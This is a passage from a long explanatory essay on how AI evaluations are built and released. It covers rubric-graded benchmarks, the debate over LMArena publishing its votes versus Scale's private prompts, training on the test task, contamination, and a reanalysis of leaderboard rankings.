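Scale AI's *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. It defines an expert more loosely, as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew but did not have to be specialists in them. One person wrote each prompt and its grading criteria, a second revised them with the writer, and a third did a final review. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per prompt, and produced 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria. Scale AI published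 all of them, along with the grading code.

Other evaluators save labour on writing the grading criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such sets. DeepResearchBench has 100 tasks designed by experts in 22 fields, but Sharma and colleagues point out that an AI model wrote its criteria. ResearchQA has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and takes many of its criteria from survey articles by researchers. This uses experts' knowledge without paying for their time, but a survey article covers what its authors considered important and may miss what a particular reader needs.

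### From a prompt to a score

A ResearchRubrics prompt asks for three ideas for an AI start-up, with a note on any company that already does something similar. Each prompt in the dataset has at least 20 criteria, but the table uses only four to keep the arithmetic short. The first two in the table paraphrase criteria from the released file and keep their weights, and the last two are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on one answer | Points |
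|---|---|---|---|
| Gives exactly three ideas | +2 | Satisfied (1) | 2 |
| The ideas can be built with tools that exist now | +3 | Partially satisfied (0.5) | 1.5 |
| Names existing competitors for each idea | +5 | Satisfied (1) | 5 |
| Names a competitor that does not exist | −4 | Satisfied (1) | −4 |

An AI model reads the answer and judges it on each criterion. The score is the total points divided by the sum of the positive weights, which here is 4.5 divided by 10, or 45%. The last criterion describes a fault, so an answer that "satisfies" it loses points. Without the imaginary competitor, the same answer would have scored 85%.

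Scale AI also tried stricter grading, which treats "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" and gives the example a score of 30%. To see which version was more reliable, the researchers had nine people grade 303 answers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of three AI judges. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each kind of verdict equal weight. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 under strict grading and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues cite 0.709 for the AI grader of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, for which physicians wrote the criteria.

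Adding a few short examples to a criterion improved agreement by up to four points, but letting an AI model expand the criteria reduced it by 15 to 20 points. Because the wording matters this much, outsiders could not reproduce an evaluator's scores with much confidence if it published its prompts with only a summary of the criteria.

### Testing the grader

Most of these sets depend on an AI grader because human graders are slow and expensive. Outsiders can test that grader only if the release includes human judgements of model answers.

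| Set | Source of the prompts | Published at release | Human judgements of answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | Written for the test | Questions and about 3,000 expert judgements | Yes |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Arena users | 500 prompts and the selection pipeline | No |
| GDPval | Professionals | 220 prompts with their files | No |
| ResearchRubrics | Writers with science or engineering backgrounds | 101 prompts, 2,593 criteria and code | No |
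| OpenAI's public-input data and CoVal | Generated by OpenAI | Prompts, rankings and about 15,000 criteria | Yes |

The public release of GDPval includes 220 tasks but lacks the human judgements, which is a large loss. OpenAI had professionals compare unlabelled work from models and from other professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and each model's result on the public tasks is based on 1,980 comparisons. OpenAI then trained an automated grader and made it available to the public for free. The grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

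That is an impressive result for a cheap substitute, but outsiders can see only the averages. If they had the professionals' votes, they could check whether the grader favours OpenAI's models or fails badly in a few occupations. They could also check the professionals' judgments, since Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that some professionals may have recognised a model by its style. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

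Researchers who reuse the tasks have had to find other checks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare AI work with an expert's, using a list of criteria for each task. The release that Patwardhan and colleagues described included neither the experts' work nor the criteria, so OpenAI has probably added to the set since. To test the judge, the study compared its verdicts with those of two other AI models, and any two of the three agreed between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time. The verdicts therefore don't depend entirely on the choice of judge, but they could still be wrong, because all three models may favor the same kind of polished but faulty spreadsheet.

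OpenAI has been more open with its surveys of the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested questions and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. OpenAI published these responses to help others study how people want AI to behave.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released the criteria in two forms. The full version has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each, including some that conflict. For example, on a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and give the Islamic context under another. The shorter version usually keeps four compatible criteria per prompt. It is easier to use, but it favours the majority of the people surveyed, and only readers with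 the full version can see which views OpenAI dropped.

The researchers tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, ranked by 982 people. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking did. Individuals often disagree, so no single score could predict all of their choices. The participants were members of the public, so the data are useful for testing a grader on contested values but not on accounting or medicine.

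MT-bench, a small set of questions with follow-ups, is the only entry in the table with expert judgements. LMSYS published about 3,000 of them in July 2023, together with its first release of conversations. Anyone can run a new AI judge on the same pairs of answers and count how often it agrees with the experts. But the answers come from models of early 2023, whose mistakes were often obvious. A judge that spots those mistakes may still miss subtler ones in a seven-hour GDPval task. Human judgements that could test this exist for GDPval, but OpenAI did not include them in the release.

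## The case for releasing everything

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, argues in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025) that LMArena should release all of its data. Dominguez-Olmedo thinks this would make the leaderboard fairer and force people to ask whether they care who is at the top.

The essay appeared on 2 May 2025, two days after Singh and colleagues published a summary of their audit. They complained that a few companies received far more arena data than everyone else, and they wanted more even sampling of models and limits such as a maximum of three unreleased models per company at a time. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger labs submit more models because they build more. Dominguez-Olmedo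 agreed that unequal access was a problem but thought limits would not fix it.

### Equal access

An arena can't hide its prompts from the companies it tests. The site normally has to send each prompt to the servers of the company whose model will answer it, and the company can keep the prompt. A company sees more prompts if it has many models on the site or if the site picks its models often. Keeping prompts secret therefore does little to protect the test from the developers with the most to gain, and mainly shuts out university groups, small companies and newcomers.

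A company gets the prompt and its own model's answer this way, but not the rival's answer or the vote. Full release would therefore give even the largest labs new data, unless the arena already shares the rival answers and votes with them.

Dominguez-Olmedo's argument depends on several factual claims:

- Training on arena data helps a model win on the arena.
- Limits can't equalise access. Companies keep what they have already collected, those with more models keep collecting faster, and rich labs can get preference data elsewhere.
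- Extra data is worth less the more a developer already has, so a rich lab's private stock would add little once everyone had the full arena file.
- Developers who get the data will use it. The essay leaves this one unstated.

All four claims are empirical, so researchers could test them. The argument also relies on the value judgement that training on this data is a fair way to improve a model. Dominguez-Olmedo thinks it can be fair, since the aim is to match people's preferences.

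The two sides disagree most about how much training on the data helps. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues measured their large gain on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, and not on the live site. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the gain, but it doesn't show that training on the data wouldn't help on the live site.

### The experiment behind the argument

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) had already examined the same problem in ordinary tests. It uses the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test while training a model. The term is broader than training on the test distribution because it includes practising a format, such as picking A, B, C or D.

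The study compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as chatbots. The main tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths problems). It grouped the models by whether they came before or after November 2023, because developers' reports began around then to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data.

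Newer models often use more computing power, so a direct comparison would be unfair. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which a model only guesses, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number of interest, θ, is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

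The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The table shows the size of θ in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Test | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
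| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Older models improved a lot with the extra training and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

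The rows on practice come from an experiment to check the cause. The researchers trained copies of the older models on the task material and left the originals unchanged. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When the researchers then gave the copies and the originals the same further training, the difference disappeared.

Results on ARC, a set of school science questions, help to rule out another explanation, that newer models had memorised test questions. Evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no lead in this format. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered choices, newer models led by 12 points. Memorised questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

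Equal training worked less well on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten choices per question. Most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, the gap after training fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. So the practice material has to resemble the test. There also has to be enough of it that adding more would make little difference, or models that started ahead would stay ahead.

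Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### From one test to many

Rankings from different tests usually conflict, even when the tests are meant to measure similar skills. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 tests, training each model separately for each test. Average agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two tests put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before equal training and 88% afterwards.

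Zhang and colleagues recommend that new tests include training data, because many no longer do. For an arena, the obvious choice is its past battles.

An independent study supports the general idea but exposes a weakness in the method. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection, so whoever chooses the training material can affect the result.

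One proposed method needs only one example with a known answer. The model learns the format from that example, then trains on the test's own questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. After this training, accuracy varied by less than 1% depending on which example was used. The method would be hard to use in an arena, because a prompt such as a request for a resignation letter has no single answer for repeated attempts to converge on, as a maths problem does.

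### Equal access is not equal training

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models themselves and controlled how much practice each one got. An arena that publishes its data gives every developer the same material, but each developer decides how much to use. The arena can't train most leading models itself, because their makers keep them closed or restrict further training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and blame the companies.

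*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English–French models, offers some theoretical support for the idea that developers would end up using the data equally. Its game model treats the benefit of training on test data as the difference between a developer's use of it and the average. Training on it also has drawbacks, including some loss of general ability. Depending on how large these are, either nobody does it or everybody does it to the same degree. If everybody does, nobody gains on the others, so the ranking is fair but the models are all slightly worse. However, the game model assumes that the drawbacks are the same for every developer, and a university group with a few graphics chips would not make the same choice as a company with a data centre.

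A ban on training towards tests would be no easier. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that outsiders can't measure how much test material a model has seen, because they don't have its training data. Some of this training is also done openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores training documents by how closely they resemble test questions and, by default, keeps only the top tenth of the text. It would be hard to forbid this without also forbidding developers to choose good data.

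The claim about diminishing value has the least support. The older models in the 2025 experiment caught up with the newer ones, which suggests that the gains from practice at multiple choice and school maths reach a limit. That may not be true of people's preferences, which are more varied and change over time. A lab could test this by training copies of one model on increasing amounts of arena data and checking whether their share of live votes levels off.

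Even after a full release, a company with many models on the site would see new prompts as users submitted them, while others would have to wait for the next data release. Equal access therefore requires continuous release, which compar:IA already practises.

### What contributors can claim

Arena visitors write the prompts and cast the votes without pay, and the company has built its business on the ranking they produce. Dominguez-Olmedo calls the result a "valuable community resource" and notes that large collections of real people's preferences are scarce. If users made the resource, it seems fair to let them and the researchers working on their behalf use it.

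Visitors get free use of leading models, but this is only loosely an exchange for their votes, and it gives the company no obvious right to keep those votes from everyone else.

The claim is stronger when taxpayers fund the arena, as they do for compar:IA, whose users receive no payment, rankings or badges. Termignon and colleagues also argue that release serves the public interest. Companies probably hold large amounts of preference data in many languages, but smaller developers and public bodies can't get it, which reduces competition and the variety of models.

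This argument is stronger for releasing votes than for releasing prompts. A user who pasted a medical letter into a prompt also has a claim over that text, and may want nobody to see it. Other contributors' interest in the data can't override that claim, so "everything" has to mean only what people agreed to share and what doesn't expose them.

### Publishing results item by item

Another argument for openness is that outsiders can't check a score without the results behind it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish each question, the test conditions, each model's answer and the score it received, in a common format. To show this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

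One example is a set of simple logic puzzles from a test called bAbI. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. Researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right. If the test measured only logic, the animal in the answer should have had little to do with the grouping. But in one group every answer was "sheep", and in another almost every answer was "wolf". The scores partly reflected which animal a model tended to name, and an average score would not have shown this.

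They also looked for questions that strong models got wrong more often than weak ones, a common sign of a faulty question, and found some in MMLU. Outsiders could run similar checks on Arena battles, even without an answer key, by looking for types of prompt where the usual ranking does not hold and reading the answers to find out why.

Releasing everything takes little extra work because the models have already produced the answers. Most of the remaining work is converting, checking and uploading the files, though an arena would also have to screen for private text.

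*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that published questions are easier for developers to filter out of training data and for outsiders to trace. This helps developers who want to avoid contamination, but it doesn't stop others from training on the questions deliberately. The paper also accepts held-out sets, access limited to verified researchers, and delayed release, so it supports publishing detailed results by default but not publishing every test question at once.

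### Would every model become the same?

If every developer trains on the same votes, every model may come to suit arena users. Someone who prefers short, blunt answers could find that no leading company makes a model that gives them.

Dominguez-Olmedo replies that the arena tests models on fresh prompts, so a high rank shows that its users like a model. This answers the charge that models would memorise old battles, but not the worry about sameness. Dominguez-Olmedo concedes that models will suit arena users, leaves readers to decide how much that matters, and welcomes heavier pressure on the ranking because it makes that decision harder to avoid. A better reply is that secrecy doesn't prevent the problem, because the companies with the most arena data can already train for these users' tastes, and most people use their models.

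*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) also offers some direct evidence. It models developers who divide their effort between skills to win as many comparisons as possible. In one example, two developers have different strengths across two equally important skills, and each is four times as productive at its stronger skill as at the other. Each puts all its effort into its stronger skill. By the example's formula, each wins two thirds of comparisons on that skill and one third on the other, so they tie overall with quite different models.

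Developers with similar methods tend to build similar models. Even developers with very different methods can end up with models with nearly identical strengths, because the same scoring rule rewards them all for the same things.

Raman and colleagues then looked at records from LM Arena and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Developers improved fastest in the categories where they were behind, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. But developers kept their particular strengths, and usage spread across more companies, so competition on a shared leaderboard has not so far made the models interchangeable.

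This evidence is only partly reassuring, because it comes from a period when developers had unequal access to arena data. Full release would make their methods more alike, and the model predicts sameness when methods are similar. The study also compares categories such as maths and coding, and two AI models could keep different strengths in those while adopting the same cheerful tone and bulleted layout.

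On the other hand, full release could bring in small developers with different aims, and developers can use the votes to avoid the majority's taste as well as to follow it. To find out what happens in practice, researchers could send the prompts from the July 2025 release to models built before and after that date by labs that previously had little arena data. They could then measure whether the newer models' answers are closer to the style that won votes.

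## The case for releasing part of the data, or none of the test prompts

Few operators publish everything. Arena releases some of its battles, the code that turns votes into scores, and its rules for testing models. It considers this enough for outsiders to audit the ranking. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models, keeps many of its test prompts private because developers could train on them. Both companies withhold most of their data, but Arena does not argue that its old prompts need to stay secret.

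### Arena's reasons for a partial release

LMArena (2025) wrote in its leaderboard policy that a steady supply of new prompts from real people protects against contamination. If this works, publishing older battles does little harm to the ranking.

LMArena also thinks developers should learn from the data, and it regards testing that helps a model satisfy millions of people as a benefit. That benefit depends on people voting for answers that serve them well, which Search Arena users didn't always do.

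Privacy is the main reason to withhold data. In 2025 LMArena promised to publish prompts and answers only where users had consented. Arena also runs automated tools that remove personal data before it shares anything.

Privacy can justify withholding text, but not votes with no text attached. Arena can label unreleased models "anonymous", as its 2025 policy allowed. Its other two arguments, that old prompts are harmless and that training on votes is good for users, favour publishing more. If both are true, publishing a full log of last year's votes would do little harm to the ranking.

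### From "data" to "a fraction"

Arena has become less specific about what it will publish. A copy of its policy page saved in December 2025 still had the text of 27 May 2025, but the version Arena dated 30 April 2026 differs on several points.

| Subject | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data in general | Arena releases "data collected from the platform" | Arena releases "a fraction" of that data |
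| Votes behind the public ranking | All of them, with model names, as of 1 July 2025 | No specific promise |
| Prompts and answers | Perhaps a portion, with users' consent | Unspecified "portions" of the data from time to time |
| Companies testing unreleased models | The rating and up to 20% of the votes, with further data on request | Results and conversation data, with no stated limit |

The most important change is the omission of LMArena's 2025 promise to share every vote used for the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. It is unclear from the wording whether the promise covered past votes or only those from July onwards, but Arena doesn't appear to have kept it in either case. It has published no log of text votes for the eight months from mid-August 2024 to mid-April 2025, and nothing after 25 July 2025.

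"A fraction" is at least accurate. Arena has also logged every change to its ranking methods since July 2025, which helps outsiders follow what it does. But it still says, as it did in 2025, that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. Outsiders can test the method by running the open code on old votes, but they can't use public data to audit today's ranking.

### What developers and academics receive

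A company can test an unreleased model, or several versions of one, on Arena under a code name. Arena keeps each model in battles until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results privately and removes the model. It also shares conversation data to help the company improve its models.

According to the 2025 policy, LMArena gave companies early access, on request, to records containing their own models' answers, sometimes with the rival model labelled "anonymous". Those records probably included the rival's answer too, since otherwise there would have been less need to hide its name. With these records and the sample of up to 20% of the votes, developers could get more from Arena than the prompts passing through their servers.

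At that rate, a company that tested ten versions with 1,000 votes each could have received up to 2,000 votes, far fewer than the 140k set contains. But those votes were recent and concerned the company's own models, so they may have been more useful to it than a much larger set about older models. Under partial release, developers therefore get recent data while the public waits for occasional samples.

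Arena may also give selected academic projects access to its datasets through its Academic Partnerships Program, under agreements that define what the researchers can use. Arena's *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* sets out the terms of the program, which pays up to $50,000 per project. The researchers work independently by default, and Arena encourages them to publish in the usual academic ways.

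Arena announced the first seven projects in September 2026. Lihua Lei of Stanford is studying whether the Bradley–Terry model is adequate when people's preferences differ. Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon are investigating whether a developer can game Arena by cheaply training a model to please voters. Arena deserves credit for funding these studies, since their findings could embarrass it.

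Controlled access also has an advantage over public release, because Arena knows who has the files and can hold those people to an agreement. However, Arena chooses both the projects and the data. Only tenure-track faculty at US institutions can apply, which excludes journalists, small AI companies and most of the world's researchers. Dominguez-Olmedo would not have qualified when arguing for full release, because the institute was in Germany.

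### The commercial value of unpublished votes

In September 2025, LMArena started selling AI Evaluations, a service that offered AI labs and other companies detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. It included "representative samples" of that feedback so that customers could audit the results. Paying customers can therefore check a recent evaluation in a way that the public can't.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* that Arena's service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. An annualised figure projects recent income over a full year, and Arena's customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if they ran fewer evaluations.

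Arena also builds products from its votes, including Max, its tool for choosing a model. Arena entered a version of Max in its own battles under the code name theta-hat, and it came first overall with 1500 points. The image model FLUX.2-dev reached second place on the live text-to-image ranking after Arena trained it on votes. Competitors can't repeat either project without similar data.

When LMArena announced its funding, Bucky Moore, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, called the site's record of model performance "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

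A current vote log with category labels would let anyone work out for free some of what Arena's customers now pay for. Commercial interest would explain why Arena doesn't publish one, but the need to keep prompts fresh and protect privacy would not. None of this proves that Arena withholds votes to make money, and it would have good reason to protect conversations even if it sold nothing.

### The argument for private prompts

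Scale AI is less confident that a public test can remain useful. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced rankings from the company's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) for coding, maths, following instructions and use of several languages. Experts wrote the prompts from scratch, and Scale promised not to publish them.

A high rank attracts customers and investment, so a developer has a motive to train on any test it can get. This contamination can also happen by accident once copies of a test spread across the internet.

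Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The test was small, and the recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Developers can log prompts during testing, even if the prompts are never published online. Scale therefore ranks a model by default only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. It may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk is low, and it then shows the model in grey with a warning.

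This rule makes private tests expensive to maintain, because each set of prompts gives only one fully trusted result per developer. When a developer releases a better model, Scale has to write new prompts or publish a score that it doesn't fully trust. New prompts make old and new scores harder to compare, so private tests are poorly suited to tracking one company's progress.

Economists have given another reason to hide part of a test. Truong and colleagues describe a model in which an employer rewards a worker for two tasks, and the worker knows better than the employer which task comes more easily. If the worker knows how much each task counts, they put their effort into whichever pays better. If the employer announces two possible sets of weights and will choose between them at random, a cautious worker spreads effort over both tasks. An evaluator could similarly announce that a score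 will combine maths and coding without revealing the proportions.

The model applies only if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does. Truong and colleagues accept that openness can work better when developers respond to a known target by making better AI models, which is the response Dominguez-Olmedo relies on.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. Outsiders would know what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does, but they wouldn't see the questions. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

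The US standards institute NIST takes a similar approach to testing face-recognition software. It often keeps the test images secret even after a test ends, but publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. Companies submit their software to NIST, so they don't need to see the images, whereas chatbot developers that run models on their own servers see the prompts.

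The proposal is less clear about scoring. Truong and colleagues include the scoring formula in the content to be hidden, because developers can optimize for a formula they know, but elsewhere they want evaluators to disclose their scoring methods. Outsiders without the questions or the formula would have almost nothing to check.

Scale doesn't keep every test private, and ResearchRubrics is one that it released in full. Scale AI now describes its leaderboards as a mixture of private sets, which prevent overfitting, and open ones, which make comparison easier. (Overfitting here means tuning a model so closely to a test that its score no longer reflects its general ability.)

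### What Showdown publishes

Scale extended this approach to human votes with SEAL Showdown, a rival to LMArena that it launched in September 2025. The voters come from Scale's network of contributors. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are not paid to vote but get free access to leading models. While a contributor chats with one model, the app occasionally offers an optional blind comparison with another. Scale knows each contributor's country, age, education and profession, so it can publish separate rankings for different groups.

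According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), Scale will not give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, and it will withhold other data from a similar source until that data is at least 60 days old. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, explains that the delay prevents developers from overfitting their models to the ranking.

Under the 60-day rule, Scale can sell similar conversations from day 61. The delay stops developers from training on this month's prompts, but people's tastes in length and tone probably change slowly, so developers could still learn what these users like from two-month-old data. Scale doesn't promise to give the public anything after the 60 days, so customers could end up with data that critics of the ranking can't see.

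Scale does publish its methods, including the formula for choosing pairs of models, the corrections for style, and the full instructions for the AI model that sorts prompts by topic and difficulty. Its technical report also describes the voters, 88.6% of whom have a college education. To protect privacy, Scale reports results only for groups of at least 100 people. Gu and colleagues published the findings of their January 2026 study of users' professions but none of the records.

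Outsiders can check Scale's ranks, but they have to take the scores and margins of error on trust. Scale ranks a model by counting the models that score higher and whose margins of error don't overlap with its own. Applying this rule to the 13 models in the first published table reproduces every rank.

Scale's corrections for length, formatting and loading time changed which model came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and GPT-5 Chat second on the uncorrected votes, but after the corrections GPT-5 Chat was first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth. Scale published both rankings, along with the separate effect of each correction.

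A critic might accept the corrections for length and formatting but reject the one for loading time. Scale found that users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledged that something else could explain the pattern. Nobody outside Scale can calculate the ranking with only the first two corrections. Scale could make this possible without releasing any prompts by publishing each battle's result with the length, formatting and loading time of both answers.

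### Trusting the operator

Bansal and Maini argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that private tests replace the risk of contamination with a conflict of interest. Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. A company in that position has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Even if it acts honestly, it may use the same people to write training data and to judge models, and those people may prefer answers that resemble their own.

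Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing the staff of two evaluation companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies on 805 new requests.

As judges, GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. In arena-style ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was.

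The choice of judge mattered, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased. Each may have slightly favoured its own copy, or one may have done so strongly while the other was fair. Bansal and Maini calculate bias figures of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both are the same difference of 93 preferences divided by different totals. The study also can't show how large the effect would be among human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in Scale's actual rankings.

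Scale replies that an evaluator can keep its prompts secret and still be open about everything else. Scale publishes its methods and tests its experts' qualifications. On Showdown, it verifies users, limits each person to one account, and gives 30 days' notice before removing a model. In 2024 it also planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work, and Truong and colleagues later described this review as still planned.

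The outside review would best answer the objection. Published methods show how Scale should calculate a score, but an independent reviewer with access to the private data could confirm that Scale followed them. NIST and the SAT's owner have earned trust without releasing current questions, but NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and outside experts monitor the SAT. Scale could also adopt an easier suggestion from Bansal and Maini and publish its financial ties to the companies it ranks. Arena, which sells evaluations to companies on its leaderboard, could do the same.

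### Three questions of fact

Supporters of full release, partial release and private prompts disagree partly about values and partly about three questions that evidence could settle.

Arena assumes that outsiders can audit its rankings with a sample of the data and open code. If researchers can find serious faults in a ranking from old votes without text, Arena has little need to publish conversations. But if the important faults appear only in complete or recent records, an occasional sample gives false reassurance.

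Scale assumes that seeing the prompts would let developers raise their scores enough to make the test unreliable. Arena expects new prompts to limit this inflation, while Dominguez-Olmedo expects large gains and wants every developer to have the same chance of them. Release may inflate scores by different amounts on a fixed set of questions and in an arena, so evidence about one doesn't settle whether to release data from the other.

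The case for withholding data depends partly on how well safeguards work. Arena uses software to remove personal details, while Scale relies on a 60-day delay and ranks models only the first time their developer encounters the prompts. If filters miss too much, even a strong scientific case wouldn't justify publishing people's conversations. Operators could publish their votes after a delay, instead of withholding them permanently, if the delay reliably protects the ranking.

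## What reanalysis of the votes has shown about the rankings

Researchers' studies of several files released by Arena mostly confirm the broad order of the models in its rankings. Neighbouring places near the top are much less certain, because a few votes can decide them. The scores also understate how often a new version of a model beats the old one. The biggest changes in order came from style control, a method from Arena's own team that adjusts the votes for answer length and formatting.

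### Recomputing a ranking

Researchers reanalyze the votes by downloading a file of them, deciding which rows to count, fitting the Bradley–Terry model and comparing the new scores with the published ones. They then change one decision at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

In December 2025, LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software behind all its leaderboards, under a licence that allows almost any reuse. Outsiders can now reanalyse the votes with LMArena's own code. The earlier public code was out of date because nobody had maintained it since LMArena became a company.

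Arena-Rank is more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because it calculates margins of error with a formula. The old code used bootstrapping, which recomputes every score on many random samples of the existing votes to see how much the scores vary. Arena compared the two methods in July 2025 and got almost the same margins. The speed helps anyone who wants to try hundreds of variations on a ranking.

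In the LMArena example on the 140k set, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124.1 points and a 95% interval of 1117.6 to 1130.5. An earlier preview of the same model ranks second with 1097.9 points, and its interval ends at 1113.8. The two intervals don't overlap, so first place is clear, but the preview could rank anywhere from second to sixth by Arena's rule for rank spreads. The preview's interval is more than twice as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, probably because it had fewer battles.

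These scores differ from the website's because the example uses a basic calculation without style control. When Arena improved its reweighting of the votes in July 2025, the margins of error widened and more models tied.

Before calculating the rankings, Arena discards about 10% of votes because they repeat very common prompts, and under 4% because the user tried to find out which model was answering. Arena-Rank works on a finished table of votes, so outsiders can't use it to check how these filters affect the rankings unless they also have the discarded votes.

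The ranking method also affects the rankings. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) gives the example of Elo, the site's original method, which has a setting for how far a single win or loss moves a score. Two people using different settings could get different rankings from the same votes. Bradley–Terry has no such setting, but anyone reanalyzing the votes still has to decide how to count ties.

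### Removing a handful of votes

Suppose models A and B have met 500 times without a tie, and A leads 252 to 248. Removing five of A's wins, or 1% of the votes, would put B ahead 248 to 247.

Removing five votes at random would reverse the order only about 3% of the time, because all five would have to be wins for A. A's original lead was also less than 3 points on the rating scale, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way, so it was too small to rely on.

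Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for such votes in real leaderboards. This is harder with many models, because a vote between any two of them can shift all the scores. There are also far too many combinations to try. In a file of 57,477 votes, there are over 1.6 billion ways to remove just two. The researchers used a shortcut:

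1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Choose a boundary, such as the one between first and second place, and take the two closest models on either side of it.
3. For every vote in the file, estimate how much the gap between those two models would shrink without it.
4. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a fixed limit.
5. Recalculate the ranking exactly and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next closest pair.

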